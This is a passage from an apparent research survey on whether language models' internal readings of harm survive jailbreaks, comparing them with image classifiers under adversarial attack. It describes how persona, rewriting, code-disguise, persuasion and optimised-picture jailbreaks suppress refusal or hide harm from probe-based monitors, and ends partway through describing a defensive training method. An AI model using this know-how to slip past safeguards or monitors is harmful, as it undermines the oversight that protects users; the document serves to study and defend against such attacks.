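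A good probe could still be redundant if the model already refuses the prompts it flags. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares harm readouts with the model's own refusals on reworded prompts. It sets each readout's threshold so that the readout flags as many harmless prompts as the model refuses, then counts the harmful prompts the readout catches. It concludes that the readouts work no better than the refusals. None of the other studies sets its threshold this way, but a developer whose model already refuses harmful prompts would need this comparison to decide whether to add a monitor.

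### Pairs that would settle it

A decisive experiment needs requests that differ in harm and in nothing a simpler classifier could use. Swapping one word isn't enough, because the word itself then gives the answer away. The harm has to come from a combination of words. Take the question "How do I make sure Grandad always swallows his heart pills?" and vary two parts of it:

| | always swallows | never swallows |
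|---|---|---|
| his heart pills | harmless | harmful |
| rat poison | harmful | harmless |

Each word now appears equally often in harmful and harmless requests, so a classifier that adds up a score for each word can't separate them. Whatever scores it gives "always", "never", "pills" and "poison", the two harmful requests together get the same total as the two harmless ones, so both harmful requests can't score above a threshold while both harmless ones score below it. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined the words into something like harm.

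The researchers would train the probe on many such sets of four and test it on sets about other subjects, such as money, cars or passwords. They would then rephrase all the requests in each set, translate them and place them in long documents. They would read activations at several layers and tokens, use separate data to choose between them, and ask the model directly about every request. The material should also include harmless questions about deaths and crimes, or the probe might learn to detect mentions of a bad outcome instead of requests to cause one.

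If the probe worked on new subjects and new wording, the model would have a harm concept that probes trained on easy data had missed. If the probe failed but the model answered correctly, the model might work out the harm only when asked, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. If the probe failed and the model also answered incorrectly, the concept would be missing. Schwarz's pairs and those of Ifebi and colleagues provide part of this test, but Schwarz didn't train a probe on his pairs, and the twins in *Minionese* still differ in words that suggest which one is harmful, such as "violence" and "peace".

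### The same test on photographs

Researchers have tested image classifiers under ordinary changes for much longer. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures with new photographs, without trying to make them difficult. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

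Classifiers lose more accuracy when the picture is damaged. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and compression to ImageNet pictures, each at five strengths. ResNet-50, then a standard classifier, correctly classified about 76 per cent of the clean pictures and about 39 per cent of the damaged ones.

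Later networks do much better. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP and compared it with an older ResNet that had the same 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. On the rebuilt test set, CLIP scored 70.1 per cent and the ResNet 64.3. On sketches of the same objects, CLIP scored 60.2 per cent and the ResNet 25.2. The categories were identical, so the difference can't come from the kind of concept. CLIP had learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, which supports the view that varied training data makes networks more robust to ordinary changes, though it did little to make CLIP more robust to static.

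A more recent study, *DINOv3* (2025), is closer in design to the harm studies. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta trained a large network on unlabelled pictures, froze it and fitted a linear probe for the ImageNet categories. The probe scored about 88 per cent on the original test set and about 81 per cent on the rebuilt one. On the standard scale for damaged pictures, which sets the error of a 2012 network at 100, the probe's error was about 20, compared with about 77 for ResNet-50.

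The 7-point loss of this cat-and-bicycle probe and the 90-point losses of some harm probes come from tests too different to show that visual categories are more robust. The rebuilt ImageNet follows the same procedure as the original, whereas HarmBench and ForbiddenQuestions have different authors, subjects and sentence forms. The image probe was trained on over a million labelled photographs, while Wang and colleagues used at most 500 requests from each collection. Chance levels also differ, because the image probe chooses among a thousand categories and the harm probe between two. On a set of only harmful requests, the harm probe's score also depends heavily on its threshold.

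A visual counterpart to Wang and colleagues' experiment would train a probe on a few hundred photographs of cats indoors and dogs outdoors, then test it on photographs of cats in gardens. The probe might well label these cats as dogs, even though the underlying network can recognise a cat in a garden.

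## What jailbreak prompts do to the internal reading of harm

Jailbreak prompts are written to get past a model's safeguards, unlike most questions asked in Swahili. When a jailbreak works, the prompt may have kept the model from representing the request as harmful, or the model may have represented it as harmful and complied anyway. A monitor that reads harm from the activations could catch the attack only in the second case.

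### Do all jailbreaks work the same way?

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) argue that jailbreaks share one mechanism. They tested four kinds of attack: token strings found by gradient search, requests rewritten by another language model, prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm, and human-written templates. They ran each attack on three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 400 harmful requests, and kept the prompts that succeeded.

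For each attack, they calculated the average shift in activations by subtracting the average activation of the original requests from that of their jailbreak versions. They compared this shift with what they call the refusal feature, a difference in means between 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions, much like Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. An attack that suppresses the feature should shift activations the opposite way. All four attacks shifted them that way in all three models, with cosines well above those for a random direction.

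This comparison leaves room for other effects. Even a cosine of 0.5 would mean that only a quarter of the shift's squared length lies along the feature, since 0.5² = 0.25. So Yu and colleagues also ran an intervention. They gave the models the successful jailbreaks again, but reset the feature to its average value for the original harmful requests:

h′ = h − (h·u)u + mu,

where u is the feature scaled to length one and m is that average. If u is (1, 0), m is 6 and a jailbreak has the activation (1, 7), the reset changes it to (6, 7). The rest of the activation stays as the jailbreak left it. The success rates of all four attacks fell dramatically, and the quality of the models' text didn't suffer.

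Yu and colleagues interpret the feature as perceived harm, which would mean that a jailbreak makes the model represent a dangerous request as benign. But if the feature only made refusal more likely, restoring it should still bring refusals back, whether or not the model had represented the request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues had already made models refuse harmless requests by adding a direction with this effect.

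Zhao and colleagues raise a similar objection. They say that earlier jailbreak studies, including Yu and colleagues', read the activations just before the reply. In their own experiments, requests grouped at that point by whether the model was about to accept or refuse them, so jailbreaks may resemble harmless requests there simply because the model accepts both. Yu and colleagues describe their token only as the last one of the user's turn, so it isn't entirely clear which token they used. Either way, their feature, like Arditi and colleagues' direction, could reflect harm, refusal or both.

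To separate harm from refusal, Zhao and colleagues scored each jailbreak the same way as ordinary requests, averaging over all layers. A positive harm score at the end of the instruction means "harmful", and a positive refusal score just before the reply means "refused".

Optimised suffixes and hand-written templates generally made the refusal score negative, but the harm score stayed high for some of these prompts. Persuasion, which surrounds a request with reasons to help, sometimes made the harm score itself negative. So most attacks may suppress refusal, as Yu and colleagues found, without all of them lowering the harm score.

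One version of Zhao and colleagues' abstract describes models' understanding of harmfulness as "more robust than their refusal decision". The scores support the narrower claim that the harm and refusal signals can diverge under attack.

### How often the harm stays readable

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm score into a detector called Latent Guard, which flags a prompt as harmful if the score is above zero. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, from which it computes the two averages. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model with 8 billion parameters trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of successful jailbreaks that each detector flagged:

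| Model attacked | Detector | Optimised suffixes | Templates | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Latent Guard | 100 | 100 | 41.6 |
| Llama 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 100 | 76.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 100 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3 | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 50.0 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2 | Latent Guard | 100 | 53.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2 | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 91.4 | 17.8 |

Each model's test set contains only the jailbreaks that worked on it, so the prompts differ between models. Llama Guard's scores therefore vary, even though it is the same classifier each time.

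Optimised suffixes got the models to comply, but both detectors still recognised the harm. Llama Guard works from the prompt's text, so a high score on these attacks may reflect how visible the harmful request remains more than how robust the target's internal concept is. Results for templates were less consistent. Latent Guard caught all of those that worked on the two Llama models but only 53.5 per cent of those that worked on Qwen2. Llama Guard caught 91.4 per cent of the same prompts, so a separate model could still recognise most of them as harmful.

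Persuasive jailbreaks are the strongest evidence against the claim that models usually represent the harm internally and comply anyway. Latent Guard missed more than half of them in Llama 2 and a quarter in Qwen2, though it still did much better than Llama Guard. The rewriting may also have made some requests less harmful, in which case a lower harm score would be partly correct.

All the prompts in this table are harmful, so the scores don't measure false alarms. When Zhao and colleagues gave Latent Guard harmless questions that the models had wrongly refused, it labelled 100 per cent of them harmless in Llama 2, 78.5 per cent in Llama 3 and 91.6 per cent in Qwen2. But those questions had no template or suffix, so Latent Guard might still be reacting to the template itself in the table's results.

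Results from Llama 3 hint that jailbreak templates themselves raise the harmfulness score. Latent Guard flagged every successful template attack on that model but only 59.3 per cent of the harmful requests the model had answered without a jailbreak. Disguising a request shouldn't make its harm easier to detect. However, the undisguised requests came from another collection and may have been milder. Putting harmless requests into the same templates would show whether the template alone raises the score.

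### Attacks that hide the harm

Persuasion isn't the only kind of attack that can change the harm reading. *HARC* reports readings for three kinds of successful jailbreak, using harmfulness and refusal directions computed from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. One kind asks the model to adopt a persona, another uses a second language model to rewrite the request, and the third disguises the request as computer code. In Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 27 of 32, each had a different effect:

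| Prompt | Harm reading of the prompt | Refusal reading of the prompt | Harm reading during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no attack | High | High | High |
| Persona | High | Suppressed | High |
| Rewriting | Negative | Active | High |
| Code disguise | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |

The persona attack fits the idea that the model represents the harm internally and complies anyway. With the code disguise, the prompt looks almost harmless on both readings, so a monitor that read only the prompt would have little to detect. The code disguise hid the harm more completely than rewriting did, but in the paper's tests it worked on 35 per cent of requests to the unmodified Llama model, against 47 per cent for rewriting.

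The refusal reading for rewritten prompts seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that this kind of attack suppresses refusal in a closely related model, but both results could be right because they use different baselines. Yu and colleagues measured the fall from the original request, while *HARC* compares the attacked prompt with harmless ones. Suppose the refusal reading is 8 for the original request, 3 for its rewritten version and 0 for a harmless request. The attack has lowered the reading by 5 but left it above the harmless level. The studies also differ in how and where they took their readings.

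The negative harm reading for rewritten prompts may partly reflect their style. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reading was negative at nearly every layer and most negative in layers 0 to 4 and 28 to 32. But *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* found near-zero readings in the model's first layers, which suggests that the model doesn't detect harm that early. The strongly negative reading in the first few layers is therefore more likely to come from style than from harm.

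This is plausible given the examples used to find the direction. The harmful ones came from AdvBench, whose requests are mostly blunt commands, and the harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations. A politely rewritten harmful request could therefore resemble the harmless examples in form alone. The paper attributes the negative reading to the rewritten prompts' syntax, which resembles that of safe or educational questions. Wang and colleagues' probes had the same weakness.

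The results for Qwen-2.5-7B are also less clear. The code disguise again made prompts look harmless, but the paper is inconsistent about rewritten prompts. In one passage they have moderate to high readings on both directions, while in another, rewriting makes the harm reading negative in both models. So the evidence that an attack can reverse the harm reading, rather than only weaken it, is stronger for Llama than for Qwen.

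### Harm that reappears in the reply

The last column of the table covers what happens after the model starts to answer. *HARC* got the model to write harmful replies by erasing its refusal direction, then averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply. The difference between the averages for harmful and harmless replies gave a harm direction for text the model is writing.

Replies to the persona and rewriting attacks clustered with ordinary harmful text along this direction. Replies to the code disguise had a weaker harm reading but were still distinct from harmless replies. So when the harm reading was negative or nearly absent in the prompt, it often returned while the model was answering. The signal in Llama was strongest in layers 8 to 28, so it doesn't depend on the choice of layer 27.

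The harm signal may return during the reply because a model processes its own earlier words as it writes, and a dangerous answer can be much more explicit than the request that produced it. The signal's return therefore doesn't show that the model detected the harm in the disguised prompt. This matters little for a monitor that can stop the reply in time.

How early a monitor could do so is less clear. The plotted readings come from the token where each category's signal peaked, and that position isn't known in advance when a monitor is in use. The monitor would also need a threshold low enough to catch the weaker signal from code disguises but high enough to avoid stopping many harmless replies.

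The refusal signal also returned during replies to the persona and rewriting attacks, but according to *HARC*, it came too late to redirect the answer. However, this signal partly overlaps with the harm signal. In Qwen, the harm and refusal directions for replies had a cosine of 0.69 at layer 27, so text with a high harm reading will tend to have a raised refusal reading too. In Llama, the cosine was only 0.27.

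Ordinary image classifiers have no counterpart to this stage, because they output a single label and don't go on to process a longer answer that might reveal the mistake. Language models offer a chance to catch a jailbreak in the reply because of how they generate text, so that chance would exist even if their concept of harm were no more robust than a classifier's concept of a cat.

### The signal depends on the layer

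Averaging readings over layers can hide large differences between layers. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer of seven open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a small neural network that read the last token of the prompt.

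Liu and colleagues altered harmful prompts by inserting words, adding framing before or after the request, or changing the scenario, for example through role play. Changing the scenario reduced the models' refusals by 41 per cent but reduced the performance of probes in the middle layers by only 6 per cent. They call this a "recognition–enforcement gap", meaning that a signal associated with harm is present in the middle of the network but the model doesn't reliably act on it.

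In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, probes in the early layers still detected most harmful requests when the framing came before the request, but probes in deeper layers missed many. Framing placed after the request mainly disrupted detection in the middle layers. For every kind of alteration, probes in at least some layers failed to detect harm reliably, so whether harm is still detectable after an attack depends partly on which layer is probed.

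Liu and colleagues also measured how far an alteration moves the activations. For each altered prompt, they computed

distance = average over layers of (1 − cosine between the altered and reference activations).

Each altered prompt was compared with the original harmful prompt and with a harmless prompt of similar content. In Qwen2.5-7B, prompts with framing before the request were at a distance of 0.09 from the harmful original and 0.22 from the harmless prompt. Framing after the request gave larger distances of 0.47 and 0.67. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, every kind of alteration tested left prompts closer to the harmful original than to the harmless prompt.

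An altered prompt usually keeps most of the original's words, so its internal representation would probably stay closer to the original's even in a network with no concept of harm. The distances are therefore weak evidence that the model still represents the harm. The probes are more informative, provided that they measure harm.

Their training data raises doubts about that. The harmful examples were 1,000 prompts with sexual content, and the harmless ones were 1,000 descriptions of scenes at home with a similar structure. The probes could learn to detect sexual content, or anything unlike a domestic scene, rather than harm. One model's probes already separated the two groups well at the first layer. Liu and colleagues say that such separation doesn't mean the model understands malicious intent.

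Other results don't settle whether the probes found a general harm signal or flag unfamiliar prompts. Either could explain why, on Llama-3.1-8B, they flagged 91.1 per cent of the prompts in a jailbreak collection that includes illegal instructions, a subject far from their training data. A detector that combined several layers also distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with 97 per cent accuracy, without further training. That favours a general signal, although the two kinds came from different collections. On a more varied collection of tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, the same detector's AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.78 across six models.

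The gap between refusals and probe readings is good evidence that altering a prompt can change a model's behaviour without erasing every internal difference between that prompt and harmless ones. It is weaker evidence that the remaining difference represents the concept of harm.

### Attacks on a different target

A larger problem affects nearly all of these results. The people and programs that produced the jailbreaks were trying to get a harmful answer and had no reason to lower the model's internal reading of harm. The image attacks used for comparison directly target the classifier's score for "cat" and lower it. A harm reading that survives a jailbreak therefore hasn't been shown to withstand the kind of direct attack that defeats the cat score.

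The harm reading could look robust simply because the harmfulness direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.1 between the two in Llama 2. If an attack moved the activations 10 units directly against the refusal direction, the harm reading would fall by only 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit. This calculation is simplified, because Zhao and colleagues read the two signals at different tokens, but the same would happen with any two nearly perpendicular directions, whatever they represent.

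The choice of prompts adds to the effect. Yu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues and *HARC* all analysed successful jailbreaks, which favours prompts that suppress refusal. For example, many prompts might lower the refusal and harm readings by unrelated random amounts, averaging 2 units each. If a jailbreak succeeded only when refusal fell by more than 4 units, the successful prompts would lower refusal by more than 4 units on average, but harm still by about 2. Refusal would look much more fragile even though the full set of prompts had affected both readings equally.

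Image classifiers show the same contrast when an attack targets one thing and the reading measures another. Su and colleagues' attack on the final label left the early layers partly readable, and in the experiment with CLIP, turning a lemon into a banana left the reading for "yellow" unchanged. The attacker had no need to change that reading, so this result doesn't show that yellow is an especially robust concept.

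Testing the hopeful argument requires comparing attacks on the cat score with attacks on the harm score in which the altered request still asks for the same dangerous help. Researchers have defeated harm readings by targeting them directly. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a single-layer probe failed every time, and a detector that combined several layers failed in up to 58 per cent of cases.

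## How much of the difference comes from pixels and words rather than from the concepts

Even if an attacker targeted a language model's harm reading as directly as others have targeted an image classifier's score for "cat", the comparison wouldn't be fair. Someone attacking an image classifier can change every pixel by a tiny amount, while someone attacking a chatbot has to replace whole words. A concept of harm might therefore look more robust than a concept of a cat only because words are harder to manipulate. Researchers can test this with models that accept both pictures and text, since an attacker can reach the same language model through either input.

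### Searching through words

The image attack works because one gradient calculation shows how to change every pixel value at once. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and an attacker with access to the model can also use gradients to compute how small changes in those numbers would affect its output. But a user can type only actual tokens, and the nearest token's numbers may be far from the changed ones.

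Suppose each token were a single number, with "pills" at 0, "poison" at 10 and no tokens in between. If a harm reading rises by 0.5 per unit at "pills", extrapolating from that gradient gives a rise of 5 for replacing "pills" with "poison". But a gradient measures the response to tiny steps, so the real change over a jump of 10 might be 12 or −3. To find out, the attacker has to run the model on the new word, then do the same for many other swaps.

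Pictures are easier to search than text, even though there are far more possible pictures, because an attacker can follow the gradient smoothly from one picture to another. An attacker who can choose 20 tokens freely from a vocabulary of 128,000 has 128,000²⁰, or about 10¹⁰², combinations. A colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible pictures has about 1.9 million digits.

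### One language model, two ways in

A vision-language model joins a language model to an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into activations. A small connecting network passes these activations to the language model as if they were tokens. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) used this design for an early comparison of attacks through pictures and through text. Its main test model was MiniGPT-4, whose developers added an image encoder to Vicuna, a chat model with 13 billion parameters, without changing Vicuna's weights. Both kinds of attack therefore targeted the same language model, with whatever concept of harm it had.

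The researchers optimised either a picture or a string of 32 tokens, which is the space a picture takes up in the model's input. They combined each with 40 harmful requests and checked ten replies per request by hand. The table gives the percentage of replies that were harmful in the way the request asked for:

| Added input | Attacks on social groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
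|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Picture, changes up to 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Picture, changes up to 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Picture, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Token string, no limit | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

All the optimised pictures raised the figure in every category. The token string took about 12 times as much computation to find, but its results were mixed, and it halved the figure for violence and crime. The gap between the pictures and the token string was smaller on a set of 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic outputs was 34.8 per cent with an ordinary picture, 53.6 per cent with the most tightly limited attack picture, 54.8 per cent with the token string and 66.0 per cent with the unlimited picture.

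The language model was the same, so a difference in how it represents harm can't explain why pictures worked better. This is good evidence that some of the difference comes from pixels and words rather than from the concepts, but it doesn't show how much. MiniGPT-4 had weak safeguards and gave harmful replies to many requests without any attack. Qi and colleagues also warned that better ways of searching over tokens might narrow the gap.

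Search methods have since improved. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) used a newer method to find token strings that jailbroke pairs of vision-language models without any picture. Some strings also jailbroke models outside the pair, with success rates of up to 100 per cent.

Gupta and colleagues also dropped the restriction to real words and optimised the numbers that a text-only language model receives in place of tokens, letting them take any value. These inputs could make the attacked models give harmful answers, though success varied widely between runs. No chatbot user could type such an input, but the result shows that models without vision have a similar weakness when an attacker can change the input continuously.

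Both studies measured what the models wrote, not a harm direction. The comparison therefore shows that pictures can defeat a safeguard more easily than token strings can, but not whether the models still represented the requests as harmful.

### A stronger image encoder

If the weakness comes from the pixels, making the image encoder more robust should help even without new training about harm. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) tested this on LLaVA, a vision-language model built on a smaller Vicuna. It replaced LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder with encoders adversarially trained on a huge collection of web images, with pixel changes of up to 4/255. That training did not involve refusing requests.

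The jailbreak test allowed changes of up to 128/255, half the full range of brightness, and combined the attack picture with about 1,200 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The model gave 503 toxic outputs with CLIP, 272 with one robust encoder and 137 with a larger one. That last figure is a drop of nearly three quarters from CLIP, which suggests that much of the weakness lay between the pixels and the language model. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers fine-tuned the language model with each encoder.

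The robust encoders also conveyed less of what was in the picture. On ordinary pictures, the larger one reduced accuracy on questions about written text from 44.1 to 24.3 per cent. In another test, where the harmful material appeared in the picture as writing and imagery, the attack succeeded 62.4 per cent of the time with CLIP and 48.1 per cent with the larger robust encoder. The lower rate may partly be because the model read the text less well and so missed some of the harmful instructions.

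Malik and colleagues tested picture captioning with much tighter limits of 2, 4 and 8/255. On a standard measure of caption quality, LLaVA with CLIP scored 126.5 on unaltered pictures and 5.8 on pictures with changes of up to 2/255. With the larger robust encoder, the score fell only from 110.4 to 89.7.

A change of 2/255 was enough to ruin a caption, while the jailbreak pictures had limits of 16/255 or more, but this doesn't show that harm is more robust than object categories within the same kind of model. These studies didn't look for the smallest change that would jailbreak a model. The tasks also differ in difficulty, because a jailbreak picture has to work with many requests, while a caption attack only has to spoil the description of one picture.

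The researchers also optimised small changes to pictures so that LLaVA would output one of three chosen sentences, including an insult and a message telling the user to reset a password. With CLIP as the image encoder and each pixel value changed by at most 2/255, this worked in all 75 trials. Tiny pixel changes can therefore produce unwanted messages as well as bad captions.

LLaVA remained vulnerable when it used both CLIP and the larger robust encoder. Its caption score under attack at 4/255 was 18.1, compared with 93.2 when it used the robust encoder alone. An attacker can use whichever route is weakest, so even a harm concept that withstood every possible wording might not protect a model whose image encoder was easy to attack.

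### The same attack in several languages

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked two open models, PALO and Parrot, in several languages. They limited pixel changes to 8/255 in the caption attacks and set no limit in the jailbreak attacks. Pictures optimised to spoil captions in one language also spoiled them in others. The jailbreak pictures led to substantial rates of unsafe output in every language tested, including Urdu and Bengali.

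Without optimised pictures, PALO had seemed safest in Urdu and Bengali. It gave unsafe answers to 4 per cent of plainly harmful requests in Urdu and 6 per cent in Bengali, compared with 24 to 33 per cent for the two models in widely used languages such as English and Chinese. But PALO rarely refused the Urdu and Bengali requests. It often failed to understand them and wrote something irrelevant, which the researchers call "safety-by-failure".

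Qwen3-VL, whose developers used multilingual data at several stages of training, showed the opposite pattern. It gave unsafe answers to 3 per cent of requests in English and 16 per cent in Bengali. The researchers didn't test it against optimised pictures.

A model may give few harmful answers because it misunderstands the requests, just as a robust encoder may block a written instruction because it fails to recognize the text. A low rate of harmful answers is evidence of a robust harm concept only if there are also signs that the model understood the requests, such as explicit refusals.

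### When an attack works on other models

If attacks exploited a concept of harm that models share, an attack found on one model should work on others. Text jailbreaks often transfer in this way, and so do pixel changes that fool image classifiers. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 vision-language models. Each optimised picture jailbroke the model it targeted but had little or no effect on other models, even those built from the same language model or image encoder. Pictures optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but failed on every model outside the group. Finding a successful picture took about as long whether or not the language model had received safety training.

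The attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. When two models started from the same weights and one received extra training data, a picture optimised against one raised the other's score for harmful, useful answers from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent on the original target. Optimising a picture against eight close relatives of a model worked nearly as well as attacking that model directly, except on one model whose training had an extra stage.

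Gupta and colleagues explain the failures by distinguishing changes to a model's input from changes to its activations. Suppose two models compute the same answer for every input, but model A stores a harm signal in the first entry of its activations and model B stores the same signal in the second. The models share every weakness to changed inputs, so a rewording that lowers the signal by 5 lowers both harm readings by 5. But an attacker who subtracts (5, 0) directly from the activations lowers A's reading by 5 and leaves B's unchanged.

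The same problem arises if B's activations are a random rotation of A's. If the activations have H entries, B's reading changes on average by about √(2/(πH)) times as much as A's. For 4,096 entries that is about 1.2 per cent, and B's reading is as likely to rise as to fall.

On this account, a picture acts on the language model much like a direct change to its activations, because each vision-language model learns its own way of connecting the image encoder to the language model. The distinction between an input and a change to activations isn't sharp, since a picture is also an ordinary input to the combined model. But Gupta and colleagues found that image jailbreaks do transfer between models that represent pictures similarly enough, which supports their account.

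In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues failed to find image jailbreaks that transfer strongly across models, but cautioned that they had not shown that none existed. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) have since reported such jailbreaks in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*.

Similar representations also help text jailbreaks to transfer. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open language models. To measure how similar two models were, they took each of a set of harmless prompts and listed the 100 others closest to it in each model's activations. They then divided the number of prompts the two lists shared by the number of distinct prompts across both. In highly similar pairs, a jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on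 the other. In less similar pairs, it was only sometimes a good predictor.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts. The two models became more similar, and jailbreaks transferred better between them. This complicates the hopeful argument, because if language models converge on similar representations by learning from similar human writing, they may share weaknesses as well as a concept of harm. The similarity measure used harmless prompts, though, so it reflects how the models represent text in general and doesn't isolate harm.

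An attack's failure to transfer is also weak evidence of whether the harm concept in any one model is robust. Schaeffer and colleagues' pictures jailbroke every model they directly targeted but failed on other models, including some with the same language model. That failure suggests the attacks exploited how each model handles pictures more than a weakness in a concept the models all shared.

### When is it still the same request?

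A limit on pixel changes, such as 8/255, makes attacks on image classifiers comparable. It also usually keeps the right answer the same, with exceptions such as the invalid pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found.

Text has no agreed limit of this kind. Counting changed words doesn't work, because replacing "always" with "never" in a question about heart pills turns a harmless request into a harmful one. Someone can also put a request for nerve gas inside a long story and change almost every word without making it less dangerous. A limit on changes in meaning would be more sensible, but someone would have to judge whether the new request is still harmful, which is the same judgment the model is supposed to make, and people may disagree about borderline cases.

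Image jailbreaks partly avoid this problem because the attacker can leave the typed request unchanged and optimise only the picture. The request remains just as harmful however much the pixels change, so researchers can allow pixel changes of up to 128/255 or set no limit. This is reasonable for testing a safeguard, but the results are hard to compare with those for a cat classifier tested at 8/255.

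Researchers also measure success differently. An image classifier's label is right or wrong, while a jailbroken model may answer vaguely, uselessly or differently each time. Angell and colleagues point out that there is no established method for sampling and judging replies, and that the choice can greatly change the results. They sampled ten replies to each prompt and had another language model score them from 0 to 1. If nine replies score 0 and one scores 0.9, the jailbreak looks weak by the average score of 0.09 but successful by the maximum of 0.9.

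### Counting the attacker's computation

Measuring attacks by the computation they take avoids the need for a limit on pixels or words. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts the arithmetic operations an attacker needs. Running a language model takes about 2NL operations, where N is its number of parameters and L is the number of tokens it processes. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 4.8 trillion operations to process 300 tokens.

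They tested three kinds of text attack with up to ten attempts or search steps per request: gradient search over tokens, rewriting by another language model, and ready-made templates such as role play. The table gives the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, at which an attack had succeeded on half of the requests:

| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
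| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3, before chat training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example replies | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

The absolute numbers in the table need some caution because they seem to leave out the computation used to judge each reply, although the method says to include it. The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model as the judge. By their own formula, judging a typical reply takes about 32 trillion operations, which is more than several of the totals in the table.

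Gradient search is the text attack most like the usual attack on images, and it required the most computation for every model in the table. Against the larger Qwen2.5 model, it needed about 18 times as much computation as templates, which succeeded on 94 per cent of requests within ten attempts. So text seems hard to search with gradients, but this offers little protection when an attacker can use methods that need less computation.

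Operation counts don't directly measure how robust a concept is. Gradient search took 20 times as many operations on the larger Qwen2.5 model as on the smaller one, but the larger model has roughly 15 times as many parameters, so each step took far more operations. The drop in success rate from 99 to 73 per cent over the same number of steps is better evidence that the larger model resisted the attack. Operation counts also leave out human effort, such as the work of inventing a role-play template that then takes few operations to run.

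The computation that templates needed also varied by about a factor of five between kinds of harm in one model, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, which was trained specifically for safety. It was highest for harassment and bullying and lowest for cybercrime. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that uneven safety training is the likely cause, because some kinds of harm appear in training data much more often than others. The model, the medium and the attack were the same, so neither pixels nor words can explain this difference. The difference is also some evidence against the idea that evaluative concepts are robust as a class, since all these requests were harmful.

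Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only text and leave models that accept pictures to future work. To separate the effect of the concept from that of the medium, researchers could attack two judgements made by the same vision-language model, whether something is a cat and whether it is harmful. They would attack each judgement through pictures and through written descriptions, and have people check that the right answer stayed the same. If the harm judgement took more computation to overturn than the cat judgement in both media, that would support a difference between the concepts. If pictures were easier to attack than words for both judgements, and the two judgements took about as much computation to overturn within each medium, the difference would come from the medium.

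## Whether a readable harm direction makes a safeguard easier to harden

Adversarial training, the standard defence for image classifiers, requires a lot of computation to search for pixel changes that cause errors. Even the best defended networks remain far from fully robust.

A readable harm signal might make a language model's safeguards easier to harden. If developers know which internal signal attackers suppress, they can suppress it themselves during training instead of searching for attacks. Researchers have tried this, as well as strengthening the signal and building alarms that read it.

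### Refusing without the refusal feature

Yu and colleagues turned their analysis of jailbreaks into a training method called Refusal Feature Adversarial Training, or ReFAT. Ordinary adversarial training on a language model's activations would look for the parameters that give the largest average value of

min over δ of z(H + δ),

where H stands for the activations on a harmful request and δ for a change of limited size. The score z measures how strongly the model favours a refusal over a compliant answer. Finding the worst δ for every request is the expensive part. ReFAT skips the search and always makes the same kind of change, which is to erase the refusal feature at every layer.

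The training loss has three parts:

loss = − p × (log-probability of a refusal, feature erased)
− (1 − p) × (log-probability of a refusal, feature intact)
− (log-probability of a helpful answer to a harmless request).

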